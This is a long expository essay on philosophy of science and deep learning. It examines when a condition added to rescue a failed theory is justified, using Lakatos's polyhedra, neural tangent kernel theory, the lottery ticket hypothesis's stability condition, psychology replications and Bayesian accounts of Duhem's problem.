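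V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has two complete surfaces, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

One response, monster-barring, is to redefine "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube isn't one. A defender of a training theory does the same by saying that the awkward result was not "real" grokking. Another response, exception-barring, is to accept the counterexamples and list them as exceptions, so that the formula holds for all polyhedra except those with cavities or tunnels. The short reply is an example of exception-barring. Such a list gives no reason to think that it is complete, and it doesn't explain why its members belong together.

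Lakatos thought it better to go back to the proof and find the step that fails for the counterexample. Cauchy's proof of the formula begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber. This works for a cube but not for a picture frame. The mathematician can then make the failed step, or lemma, a condition of the theorem, which now covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat this way. Lakatos called this lemma-incorporation. A later step requires faces without holes, which becomes a further condition. If a counterexample contradicts the theorem but none of the stated steps, the proof must contain a hidden assumption, which the mathematician then has to find.

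A condition found by going back to the proof comes with a reason, and the reason applies to cases nobody has looked at yet. Smid gives the example of bread from the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit, where at least five people died after eating it. "All bread nourishes, except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit that month" is true but doesn't explain the exception. "All bread nourishes unless it contains a poison, and this bread contained ergot" does explain it, so people in other villages can learn from it what to check for.

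The reason for adding a condition also narrows the choice of which condition to add. When many settings changed between the runs where a theory worked and the one where it failed, the results alone can't show which change mattered, but finding the step in the derivation that broke may help identify it.

This method can be abused because derivations about neural networks rely on idealisations such as infinite width, so a defender can nearly always find a broken step. The defender should also show that the break is large enough to matter, preferably with evidence that the theory's errors grow as the break gets worse.

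A condition taken from a proof can also be too strict, because the conclusion may be true in cases where the proof doesn't work. For example, a cube with a square tunnel through it, and a ring-shaped face at each end of the tunnel, has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces. It can't be stretched flat, as the proof requires, but the formula still holds, since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

### Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel

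A theory of very wide networks is a good example of a condition that comes from a derivation. A network's output f for an input x depends on its weights w. With w₀ for the weights at the start of training, there is a standard approximation that is accurate while w stays close to w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x) · (w − w₀)

Here g(x) lists how fast the output would change with each weight at the start of training, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of the input, but it is a straight-line function of the weights, so training it is as simple as fitting a linear regression. The course of training then depends on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much learning from one input x′ changes the output for another input x:

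K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

If the loss is squared error and the steps are small, theorists can work out the trained network's predictions and accurately forecast how well it will do on new data.

A network can learn while its weights stay close to where they began, because many small changes can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose an output depends on 10,000 weights of size about 1, and moving any one of them by 0.01 changes the output by 0.0001. If all of them move by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 1, though each weight has changed by only 1 per cent. In a wider network, each weight has to move even less.

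The derivation ignores every term beyond the linear one, which is valid only if the weights barely move. This is called lazy training, a name Simon credits to Chizat and colleagues (2019). In rich training, the weights move substantially and the network's internal representation of its inputs changes. The kernel theory leaves this out, so it often overestimates how much data a network needs.

Width cannot be the condition that decides whether the theory holds, although someone might infer from a list of successes and failures alone that it holds for very wide networks and fails for narrower ones. Even an infinitely wide network trains richly if theorists shrink the last layer's starting weights faster as the network widens, and a narrow network can be lazy. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that Simon reproduces, a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three.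 When the researchers multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. When they kept the width the same but multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

Researchers can measure how far the weights have moved from their starting values without looking at any test results. They can also train the straight-line version alongside the real network and measure how much the two differ. The theory's defenders still have to decide how much movement is too much, but both sides can see the number they are disputing.

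The condition greatly limits the theory, because it excludes the changes in internal representation that make deep networks so capable. The theory still covers some cases of practical interest, since Simon cites recent evidence that fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further, is close to lazy. But supporters cannot use the theory's success in lazy networks to explain how rich ones learn.

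### Four kinds of condition

The examples so far suggest a way of sorting scope conditions by where they come from and how anyone could tell whether they hold.

| Kind of condition | Example | Effect on the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from the theory | The weights barely move (kernel theory) | Narrows it for a reason that extends to untried cases |
| Measurable before the outcome | The network is a transformer | Narrows it, but leaves clear cases in which it could fail |
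| Vague | The network is large enough | Lets defenders decide after each result whether the case counts |
| Defined by the outcome | Nothing interfered with weight decay, where the only sign of interference is a failed prediction | Leaves nothing that could count against it |

A condition may belong to more than one kind. The best conditions are both derived and measurable, as laziness is. A condition that is measurable but not derived, like the restriction to transformers, may well be true, but its only support so far is the runs that suggested it. A derived condition can also be vague. If a derivation requires "small enough" steps and nobody says how small, a defender can blame the step size for any failure.

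Lakatos's dialogue contains an example of a condition defined entirely by the outcome. If we call a polyhedron Eulerian when V − E + F = 2, the formula holds for all Eulerian polyhedra by definition, so we learn nothing about which polyhedra satisfy it.

Conditions can move from one kind to another. "Large enough" becomes measurable once somebody writes "at least 100 million weights". The elastic limit is useful, even though its definition as the point at which a spring stops obeying Hooke's law sounds empty, because engineers can measure it on one sample of steel and use it to predict how another piece will behave. If a defender's only reason for saying that a network is outside the theory's range is that the theory failed there, the defender should look for a similar link to something measurable.

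### The theory of prime-valued weights

A new condition needs to be more than measurable, as Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) show with a deliberately absurd theory in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They used one published set-up for grokking and one for double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. They rounded every weight to the nearest whole number and counted how many were prime. In results averaged over ten random seeds, the count closely followed test performance in both set-ups, and calculating it required no test labels. They suggested, as a joke, that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data favour prime weights.

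Weights that round to 0 or 1 are never counted, because neither number is prime. In the grokking experiment, most weights start close to zero and grow only later in training, when test accuracy also rises. In the double descent experiment, the larger networks also have more weights to count. The size of the weights therefore accounts for the pattern, though Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that even this explanation would be very illuminating.

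Someone could easily turn the count into a scope condition, such as "the theory holds only in networks with enough prime weights". This condition would be measurable in advance and would fit two different phenomena, but there is no reason to think that primes matter. It can also be tested directly in ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU layer's incoming weights and biases by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but usually changes the number of primes a great deal.

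Jeffares and van der Schaar contrast narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which fit one phenomenon and imply nothing about others, with broad explanatory theories. In their view, phenomena such as grokking and double descent rarely matter in practice, so researchers should study them mainly to improve broader theories. Double descent was valuable because it challenged the standard belief that making a model larger will not help once its test error has started to rise with size.

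Jeffares and van der Schaar also want researchers to prefer explanations with practical uses, but a judge should be careful to keep usefulness separate from truth. They acknowledge that two explanations can be equally accurate but "unequal in their utility". One of their examples is a complete record of every calculation in a training run, which is perfectly accurate but teaches nobody anything general. Conversely, engineers still use Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's theory has replaced it as an account of gravity. When critics say that some research serves only curiosity, they answer that most people in the field want their work to be useful. That is a fair point about what to study, but it doesn't help decide whether a condition is correct. Their demand that a theory make successful predictions beyond the setting it came from does help, because a false condition is more likely to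 fail there.

### Against strict rules

A strict ban on ad hoc changes would have ruled out some ideas that turned out to be right. If the Earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Nobody could detect this shift in Copernicus's time, so he supposed that the stars were much further away than people thought. This idea had no independent support and clashed with accepted views, and Schindler counts it as ad hoc. Astronomers finally detected the shift in 1838, almost 300 years after Copernicus published his system.

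Cases like this led Lakatos to deny that there is instant rationality in science. A programme may degenerate for a long time and then recover, so a poor record is never final. One objection is that defenders can always ask for more time. Lakatos allowed them to continue as long as they kept an honest account of which predictions had failed and which changes had led to nothing new.

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought that this undermined Lakatos's position. Feyerabend argued that Galileo, whom everyone regards as a great scientist, broke philosophers' rules for good science. He then presented Lakatos with a dilemma. If the rules require scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, scientists will abandon some that would have recovered. If the rules are only for assessing programmes and don't require anyone to act, they hardly differ from "anything goes". Lakatos said that his rules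 were for assessment, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he left no developed answer to the dilemma, which remains an open problem.

The dilemma is less troubling when judging a repaired theory than when deciding which research to fund. A judge can say that a theory has no confirmed new predictions without telling its supporters to stop work. That assessment is useful because other people have to decide whether to rely on the theory in the meantime.

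A more radical objection is that there is no ad hocness to assess. The historian Gerald Holton found that scientists describe the ad hoc hypotheses they accept with words such as "natural" and "elegant", and those they reject with words such as "contrived" and "ugly". *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (Hunt, 2012) concludes that these judgements come from individual scientists' aesthetic sense, and that the term "ad hoc" is unhelpful. Scientists may even stop calling a hypothesis ad hoc when later data favour it. Schindler replies that people who disagree about a hypothesis may be mistaken, and that if ad hoc hypotheses were as good as any others, scientists could patch up any theory at will.

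Hunt seems to be right about the term "ad hoc" but to underestimate what a judge can do without it. Votsis avoids the term and tries to measure one specific fault, how far a hypothesis consists of unrelated parts. Roughly, two parts are unrelated if they share no consequences, if learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other, and if they imply nothing new together. He admits that the measure is not yet practical, but it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Two people could likewise disagree about whether it is ad hoc to limit the weight-decay theory to transformers. They should still be able to agree that the restriction adds no new predictions, and that the longer reply depends on a weight norm that somebody can look up.

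## Testing the condition on new cases

Looking up the weight norm in the saved recurrent run would check one consequence of the defender's longer reply, that something other than weight decay had shrunk the weights. It would not show that the amended theory holds for any other network. That requires an independent test, which checks the scope condition against results that nobody used to formulate it. Lakatos's lemma-incorporation can supply a good reason for a condition, but only new runs can show whether real networks behave as the amended theory predicts.

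### What a fair test needs

The tester needs to tell whether the condition holds without looking at the outcome. In the invented example, a researcher could train 20 new recurrent networks without weight decay and measure each one's weight norm at step 5,000, while test accuracy is still no better than guessing. The researcher would then write down which networks the theory predicts will generalise late. Someone who measures the norm after seeing which networks generalised can easily settle doubtful cases in the theory's favour.

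The new cases should include some that meet the condition and some that don't. Suppose the norm fell in all 20 networks and all 20 generalised late. The same thing would happen if recurrent networks always generalise late, whatever their norm does. Testing whether the norm matters also requires networks whose norm stays level. A defender who blames a failed prediction on the absence of C is claiming that C makes a difference, and so should expect a different result where C is false, even though a theory of the form "if C, then T" implies nothing about those cases by itself.

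Even if the predicted result occurs in every case where the condition holds and in no case where it doesn't, the match could have another cause, such as a learning rate that both shrinks the weights and delays generalisation. The tester should therefore switch the condition on and off while keeping everything else fixed, as grokking researchers have tried to do by clamping the weight norm. This is rarely fully possible because training settings interact. Switching the condition in two unrelated ways helps, because the two methods are unlikely to share side effects.

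Finally, the test should include cases where rival conditions lead to different predictions. Restricting the theory to transformers, for example, also fits the failed run. To separate this condition from the weight-norm explanation, the researcher could look for a transformer whose weight norm falls without weight decay. This transformer should generalise late if shrinking weights are what matters, but not if the theory holds for all transformers.

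### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Researchers have applied most of these checks to one repaired claim about training pruned networks. Pruning removes weights from a network by fixing them at zero. Engineers could often prune 90 per cent of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy, but the resulting sparse network was hard to train from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) suggested that the sparse network needed the right starting weights. They proposed that a randomly initialised, dense (unpruned) network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights for at most as many steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

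They looked for tickets as follows, with W₀ for the starting weights:

1. Train the network to the end.
2. Prune a fixed share, often 20 per cent, of the remaining weights, choosing those closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values in W₀.
4. Repeat until the network is as small as required. At 20 per cent a round, about 11 per cent of the weights are left after ten rounds.

In LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights trained on MNIST, the subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy until only about 3 per cent of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same subnetworks new random starting weights, accuracy began to drop when 21 per cent remained. They also found such subnetworks, which they called winning tickets, in three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They conjectured, without testing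 it, that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. This conjecture makes the hypothesis part of a theory of training dynamics.

Frankle and Carbin themselves reported finding no tickets in two deeper networks at the usual learning rate of 0.1. They found tickets in one, VGG-19, after adding warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero. In the other, a residual network with 20 layers, they found tickets only at lower rates. A rate of 0.01 was enough without warm-up but made the full network less accurate, and a rate of 0.03 with warm-up avoided that loss of accuracy. They had not tried ImageNet, a far larger image collection. But they treated the trouble with learning rates as a weakness of their search method and wrote that the hypothesis "proposes that this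 property applies in general", so a neutral reader would have expected large networks to contain tickets.

### The failures in larger networks

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained pruned networks on CIFAR-10 from either their original starting weights or random ones, averaging results over five runs. With 80 per cent of a ResNet-50 pruned and a learning rate of 0.1, the original weights gave 91.8 per cent accuracy and random ones gave 91.7. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights gave 90.9 per cent and random ones gave 89.7, but the lower rate also reduced the unpruned network's accuracy. They concluded that the learning rate explained why their results disagreed with those of Frankle and Carbin.

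Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a transformer that translated English into German, pruning between 50 and 98 per cent of the weights. None of the subnetworks they retrained from the original starting weights did as well as networks pruned gradually during training. Gale, Elsen and Hooker described the results as strong counterexamples, and thought the most likely cause was the scale of the models and the complexity of the tasks.

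Neither study could refute the hypothesis as worded, which is only that a good subnetwork exists. LeNet has about 2 to the power of 266,000 possible subnetworks, and pruning examines a handful. Predicting that pruning will find a ticket also requires the auxiliary hypothesis that pruning finds tickets wherever they exist. A defender can always give up the auxiliary hypothesis and say that pruning missed the ticket, but then no feasible experiment could count against the original hypothesis.

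### Rewinding to an early step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, changed the third step of the search by rewinding the surviving weights to W_k, their values at an early training step k, instead of resetting them to W₀. For three large networks on ImageNet, rewinding to a point 3.5 to 6.6 per cent of the way through training produced subnetworks that were 50 to 70 per cent smaller and lost no accuracy. The revised hypothesis was that such a subnetwork exists at some step k much smaller than the total number of steps.

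On its own, this would have been a poor repair, because "much smaller" is vague and a researcher who fails when rewinding to step 500 can try step 1,000. Choosing the step is awkward even for someone acting in good faith. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks with Self-Supervision* (2020) notes that comparable rewinding points are hard to pick when the amount of data, the batch size or the learning rate varies.

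But Frankle and colleagues also had an idea about why k mattered. Warm-up had helped, and it lowers the learning rate only at the beginning, so sparse networks might be especially sensitive early in training to noise from the random order of examples. If so, subnetworks rewound to a later step should be less affected by that noise, and their accuracy should improve as the effect shrinks. Both predictions were correct. At this stage they measured the effect of noise by the distance between the final weights of two runs.

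### The stability test

The same group replaced that distance with a better measure. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested a subnetwork in these steps:

1. Take the network's weights at step k and set the pruned ones to zero.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end with identical settings, except that each sees the examples in a different order and with different random alterations.
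3. Call the final weights W_A and W_B, and move in a straight line from one to the other. Each point on the line is a network with weights αW_A + (1 − α)W_B, where α runs from 0 to 1. Measure the error E at 30 evenly spaced points.
4. Subtract the average error of the two trained copies from the highest error on the line:

instability = max E(αW_A + (1 − α)W_B) − ½[E(W_A) + E(W_B)]

5. Count the subnetwork as stable if the average instability is below 2 percentage points. The average covers three sets of starting weights with three data orders each.
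6. Separately, check whether the subnetwork matches the full network's accuracy.

Suppose the two copies have errors of 8 and 9 per cent. If the highest error on the line between them is 9.5 per cent, the instability is 1 point, and the subnetwork is stable. If the error rises to 60 per cent halfway along, the instability is 51.5 points, and the copies have reached separate solutions. Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected when the error does not rise along the line between them.

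Frankle and colleagues first applied the test to subnetworks reset to W₀ in nine set-ups. In five, the subnetworks were stable and came within 0.2 points of full accuracy. In the other four, they were unstable and fell short by 2.4 to 3.2 points. When the researchers rewound those four to later steps, the subnetworks became stable and reached full accuracy at about the same rewinding step.

| Network and data | Accuracy lost when reset to W₀ | Subnetwork becomes stable | Full network becomes stable |
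|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | Step 500 (0.8% of training) | Step 2,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | Step 1,000 (1.6%) | Step 1,000 (1.5%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | Epoch 5 (5.5%) | Epoch 18 (20%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | Epoch 6 (3.5%) | Epoch 28 (16%) |

Rewinding can work even when the network is far from fully trained. At epoch 5, ResNet-50 still had an error of about 55 per cent, against 24 per cent at the end. Because copies made later have less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on the unpruned ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every copy the full number of training steps, and found the same instability.

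The tester has to train both copies to the end before measuring instability, so the measurement isn't available before the outcome. But it doesn't depend on whether the subnetwork matches the full network, because the error can stay flat along the line between two poor networks. Randomly pruned subnetworks in LeNet came close to this, because the error rose only slightly between the copies although both fell short of full accuracy. A tester could have one person calculate the instability and record a prediction before anyone else compares the accuracies.

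However, rewinding both makes the subnetwork more stable and gives it weights that have already learned something. Either change might improve accuracy, so rewinding does not isolate the effect of stability.

### Other ways to make training stable

Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, made training stable without rewinding by using larger batches, which give less noisy gradients. If stability is the condition, large enough batches should bring back winning tickets at the original starting weights, W₀, and they did for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. At the conventional batch size of 128, W₀ was no better than random starting weights. It began to help at a batch size of around 512 and had a clear advantage at larger sizes. Instability fell over the same range.

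This intervention also has a side effect. Maene and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed, so a run with batches of 1,024 took an eighth as many steps as one with batches of 128. Their warm-up results avoid this problem because warm-up doesn't change the number of steps. Warm-up helped at batch sizes around 512, where training was barely stable, and made little difference at large batch sizes, where it was already stable.

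McDermott and Parhi (2025), in *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, changed which weights were kept. They chose the weights to prune by training on a few synthetic images that summarised the real data. In two small networks, this produced subnetworks that were stable from W₀, though the full networks were not. These subnetworks reached a higher loss than ordinary pruned ones, so stability is not enough for good performance. When McDermott and Parhi started ordinary pruning from a stable subnetwork, the winning tickets they found on subsets of ImageNet had a tenth as many weights as before.

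The ImageNet results fit a condition based on the stability of the subnetwork, rather than the stability of the dense network, as McDermott and Parhi describe it. ResNet-50's subnetworks already matched full accuracy at around epoch 5, but the dense network didn't become stable until epoch 18.

*The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), by another group, reports a looser version of the pattern in tickets adapted from one residual network to another of a different depth. On the line between two trained copies, accuracy fell by up to 8.72 per cent for tickets from a network of similar depth and by up to 69.72 per cent for tickets from a much shallower one. The less stable tickets were also less accurate. Neither kind would pass the 2-point threshold, so the result supports a gradual relationship rather than a sharp boundary.

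The rival conditions fit the results less well. Scale and complexity cannot be the deciding condition, because ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 has winning tickets at some learning rates and batch sizes but not at others. LeNet and ResNet-20 are also almost the same size. The learning rate clearly matters, but both rewinding and larger batches restored good subnetworks while the rate stayed at 0.1. A high learning rate is therefore more plausibly one cause of instability than the deciding condition itself.

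Maene and colleagues also tested Evci and colleagues' explanation of why stability matters. On this view, a ticket succeeds by relearning the solution it was pruned from, and unstable training prevents this. Maene and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushed each retrained network away from all earlier solutions. The tickets then did no better than networks with random starting weights, which the term hardly affected. But the random networks were already ending up far from the earlier solutions, so the term had little to change, which weakens the control. When Maene and colleagues instead pulled unstable networks towards earlier solutions, they did recover tickets, though these performed worse than rewound ones.

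### Did the original claim survive?

Critics can fairly say that the proposers of the lottery ticket hypothesis gave up their original claim, which was about starting weights and raised the hope of training small networks from the beginning. In the larger networks, under standard settings, the evidence is for subnetworks that appear only after some training, and Frankle and colleagues themselves stopped calling these winning tickets. Maene and colleagues pointed out that if tickets relearn an earlier solution, there may be no way to find them without training the dense network first.

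Supporters can reply that the new condition is justified. It sorted the known successes and failures, and researchers outside the original group then used it to produce winning tickets where earlier searches had failed. Those new successes would have been very unlikely if the condition only excused the failures.

Both are right, because they address different claims. The claim that dense networks in general contain winning tickets has lost most of its support, and it remains unrefuted mainly because nobody can search every subnetwork. The version limited to training that is stable from the start has been well supported. Small networks continue to behave as Frankle and Carbin described. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), for example, a small CIFAR-10 network with 90 per cent of its weights pruned scored 83.7 per cent when trained from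 its original starting weights and 80.9 per cent from random ones. The claim that very sparse subnetworks reach full accuracy only when they are stable is new, and confirming it gives no evidence that large networks contain winning tickets under standard settings.

Accounts of the subject often fail to distinguish these claims. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) states the hypothesis in its original, unrestricted form and then adds that large networks need rewinding. Jeffares and van der Schaar write that the evidence strongly indicates that the hypothesis holds. This overstates the evidence unless they mean only that such subnetworks exist.

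Researchers also have not yet derived the condition. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), no one has explained why linear mode connectivity occurs, and *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) treats what a ticket preserves as an open question. Without a derivation, researchers have little basis for predicting which untried kinds of network will be stable, so they have to measure each one.

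### A condition that failed its test

Psychologists have carried out a larger and stricter test of a scope explanation. In 2015 the Reproducibility Project: Psychology tried to repeat 100 published findings and succeeded with fewer than 40 per cent. Critics replied that some replications had failed because their samples were too small and the replicators had ignored expert advice about the design. In effect, the critics said that the original findings held only under a condition that the replications had not met.

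In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues tested this reply on ten of the findings. The original authors had objected to each replication's design before data collection, and only one of the ten replications had produced a statistically significant effect. Before collecting new data, the team revised each protocol to meet those objections, sent it for peer review and preregistered the analysis. They then ran the revised and unrevised protocols side by side in three to nine laboratories per finding. The median total sample was about 1,280 people, compared with 76 in the original studies.

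The team measured each effect as a correlation, r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The median was .05 with the revised protocols and .04 with the unrevised ones, compared with .37 in the original studies. When the team combined all the evidence on each finding, including the original study, the median was .07.

In this test, unlike in the lottery ticket studies, the experts had named their conditions before the first replications, and the team fixed its analysis in advance and varied the protocol directly. If the replications had failed because they didn't follow the experts' advice, the revised protocols should have produced clearly larger effects.

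The result does not rule out conditions that nobody has identified. Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due* (2020) quotes one of the researchers, Christopher Chartier, as saying that if the original findings are credible, the conditions needed to obtain them "are not yet known". For example, both protocols ran years after the original studies appeared in 2008, so comparing the protocols could not detect an effect that depended on when the studies were run. His teammate Hans IJzerman warned against concluding that expertise is irrelevant, because the team chose studies that had already failed to replicate and that expertise might not have been able to fix. There were also hints that the revised protocols did slightly better for one or two findings.

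Appealing to an unknown condition defends a theory no better than appealing to the unspecified disturbances that Hempel warned about. A defender has to name a condition that someone can test.

### Common faults in these tests

Many tests use too few seeds. Suppose a subnetwork is as accurate as the full network on average, and the accuracy of each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A researcher trains each once and decides that the subnetwork fails to match if it is more than 0.2 points behind. If the variation follows a bell curve, the researcher will wrongly decide that it fails about 32 per cent of the time. Averaging nine independent runs of each reduces this to about 8 per cent. Runs that share starting weights are not fully independent, so three sets of starting weights with three data orders each give less information than nine independent runs. Maene and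 colleagues used three seeds, which is enough to show a large effect but not to locate a boundary precisely.

Another mistake is to change the threshold after seeing the results. A subnetwork with an instability of 2.5 points that still reaches full accuracy is a counterexample to a threshold of 2. The researcher may have good reason to raise the threshold to 3, but then needs new runs to test it. Frankle and colleagues defended their threshold by pointing to similar rises in error in earlier studies of connected networks, which is better than choosing whatever number best separates one's own results. The rewinding step should also be chosen before the test, because trying ten steps and reporting the best gives the hypothesis ten chances to succeed. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks with Self-Supervision* set the step in advance for all its ImageNet experiments, at the point where the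 network had processed 3.84 million images.

Researchers also sometimes measure a condition only where the theory already works. For their main comparison, Frankle and colleagues pruned each network to the most extreme level at which some rewinding step was known to give full accuracy. A comparison restricted to those levels could not have revealed a subnetwork that becomes stable but never matches the full network's accuracy. They then tested the whole range of pruning levels in ResNet-20 and VGG-16, and found such cases. When less than about 13 per cent of the weights remained in ResNet-20, or 1.2 per cent in VGG-16, no rewinding step they tried gave full accuracy, although the error still fell when the subnetworks became stable. ResNet-20 with more than 80 per cent of its weights left could reach full accuracy even when they pruned it at random. Stability therefore determines whether a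 subnetwork can reach full accuracy only between these limits. Testing the full range on ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so this work does not show where the limits lie for the larger networks.

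## How much belief should survive

Even a well-designed test of a scope condition leaves some doubt, and people often need to judge a repaired theory before anyone has run such a test. The usual way to quantify this doubt is Bayesian reasoning, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities and updates them according to how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. After a failed prediction, it can be used to work out how much the failure should count against the theory and how much against the assumption that its condition was met. Critics object that the result depends too much on the probabilities people start with.

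### Dividing the blame

In the invented example, a recurrent network generalised late without weight decay. Let T be the theory that shrinking weights cause late generalisation, and let C be the condition that only weight decay could shrink the weights in that network. T rules out late generalisation in that network only if C held. Suppose that before the run a judge gave T a probability of 0.7 and C a probability of 0.6, and treated them as independent.

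The judge also needs likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the failure in each case. If T is true and C held, only a fluke or a measurement error could produce late generalisation, so the likelihood is 0.05. If T is true and something else was shrinking the weights, late generalisation would be unsurprising, so the likelihood is 0.8. If T is false, the judge has no strong expectation and uses 0.5.

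| Case | Probability before the run | Likelihood of the failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, C held | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| T true, C did not hold | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.224 |
| T false, C held | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| T false, C did not hold | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.060 |

The products add up to 0.395. By Bayes's theorem, the new probability of each case is its share of that total:

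new P(T) = (0.021 + 0.224) / 0.395 = 0.62

new P(C) = (0.021 + 0.090) / 0.395 = 0.28

The probability of T has fallen only from 0.7 to 0.62, while that of C has fallen from 0.6 to 0.28, so the failure counts mainly against the condition. But if the judge had been 95 per cent sure that C held, the same failure would have reduced the probability of T to 0.29. A failed prediction lowers belief in a theory much more when people had good reason to think that its condition was met.

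Someone can then check the saved weights. If their norm stayed level, C held, and T's share of the two remaining rows is 0.021 out of 0.111, or 0.19. If the norm fell, T's share of the other two rows is 0.224 out of 0.284, or 0.79. That is higher than before the run, because late generalisation in a network with shrinking weights was more likely under T than under its rivals.

Suppose instead that nobody saved the weights, so a researcher trains new recurrent networks and uses their early weight norms to predict which will generalise late. The judge thinks that these predictions will succeed with probability 0.9 if the repaired theory is true and 0.2 if it isn't. Success raises T to

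(0.62 × 0.9) / (0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.2) = 0.88

and failure lowers it to

(0.62 × 0.1) / (0.62 × 0.1 + 0.38 × 0.8) = 0.17

The effect of a successful test depends as much on the 0.2, the probability of success if T is false, as on the 0.9, the probability of success if T is true. If the test included only networks whose norm fell, the 0.2 might become 0.8, and success would raise the probability of T only from 0.62 to 0.65.

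### How well the rivals do

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling applied this reasoning to a nineteenth-century problem about the moon, which seemed to be slowly speeding up. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, which astronomers considered a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers hardly doubted Newton's theory and instead gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

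Dorling gave the relevant part of Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption about friction 0.6. He took the observation to be 50 times more likely if the assumption was false than if it was true and the theory was wrong. The theory's probability then fell to 0.897 and the assumption's to 0.003.

In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) gave Newton's theory a lower starting probability than the assumption, 0.6 against 0.9, yet the theory fell only to 0.56 while the assumption fell to 0.067. This was mainly because almost every serious rival to Newton's theory had the same difficulty with the moon. Dorling estimated that only about 2 per cent of the probability given to rivals belonged to ones that could explain the effect without friction.

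The same happens in the worked example. If the likelihood of late generalisation when T is false were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the probability of T would fall from 0.7 to 0.48. If it were 0.1, the probability of T would rise to 0.89, even though T's prediction had failed. Dorling's example of such a rise is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The predicted effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still took the result as support, because even roughly that kind of effect would have been very unlikely without such currents.

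Dorling thought that theories in the social sciences seldom have this protection, because it is usually easy to find a plausible rival that explains the awkward result. Theories of neural network training are probably in a similar position. Researchers tend to propose several explanations for a surprising training run, so a defender of one theory can't assume that its rivals would have explained the result equally badly.

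### Strevens's formula and the assumptions behind it

In 2001 Michael Strevens proposed a formula that needs only the starting probabilities. It appears in Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, a review of why people keep beliefs that evidence seems to contradict. With P(C|T) for the probability that C held if T is true:

new P(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(C|T)) / (1 − P(C|T) × P(T))

With the worked example's starting values of 0.7 and 0.6, Strevens's formula gives 0.48, while the full calculation gives 0.62. They differ because Strevens assumed that a failure affects T only by ruling out the combination of T and C. This treats every other combination as having predicted the failure equally well, including those in which T is false. Fitelson and Waterman objected in 2005 that this assumption is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. The example supports their objection,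 since the judge expected late generalisation with probability 0.8 in one of those cases and 0.5 in the others. The formula is a reasonable shortcut only if the rivals did predict the failure.

Gershman points out that the formula also favours the defender by assuming that T fits the failure perfectly once C is dropped, as if some alternative assumption that explains the failure were always available. A likelihood close to 1 may be justified if the defender can say what else was shrinking the weights, but not if they say only that something must have interfered, because most interference wouldn't produce late generalisation. If the judge lowers that likelihood from 0.8 to 0.3, the probability of T falls to 0.41.

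Gershman treats "ad hoc" as only a label for hypotheses that were improbable beforehand but fit the data well. He uses the Bayesian analysis to explain how people think, and leaves open whether they should think that way. On his account, the same rational process can preserve a sound theory or lead someone to a preposterous belief, depending on their initial beliefs.

### Earning a defence

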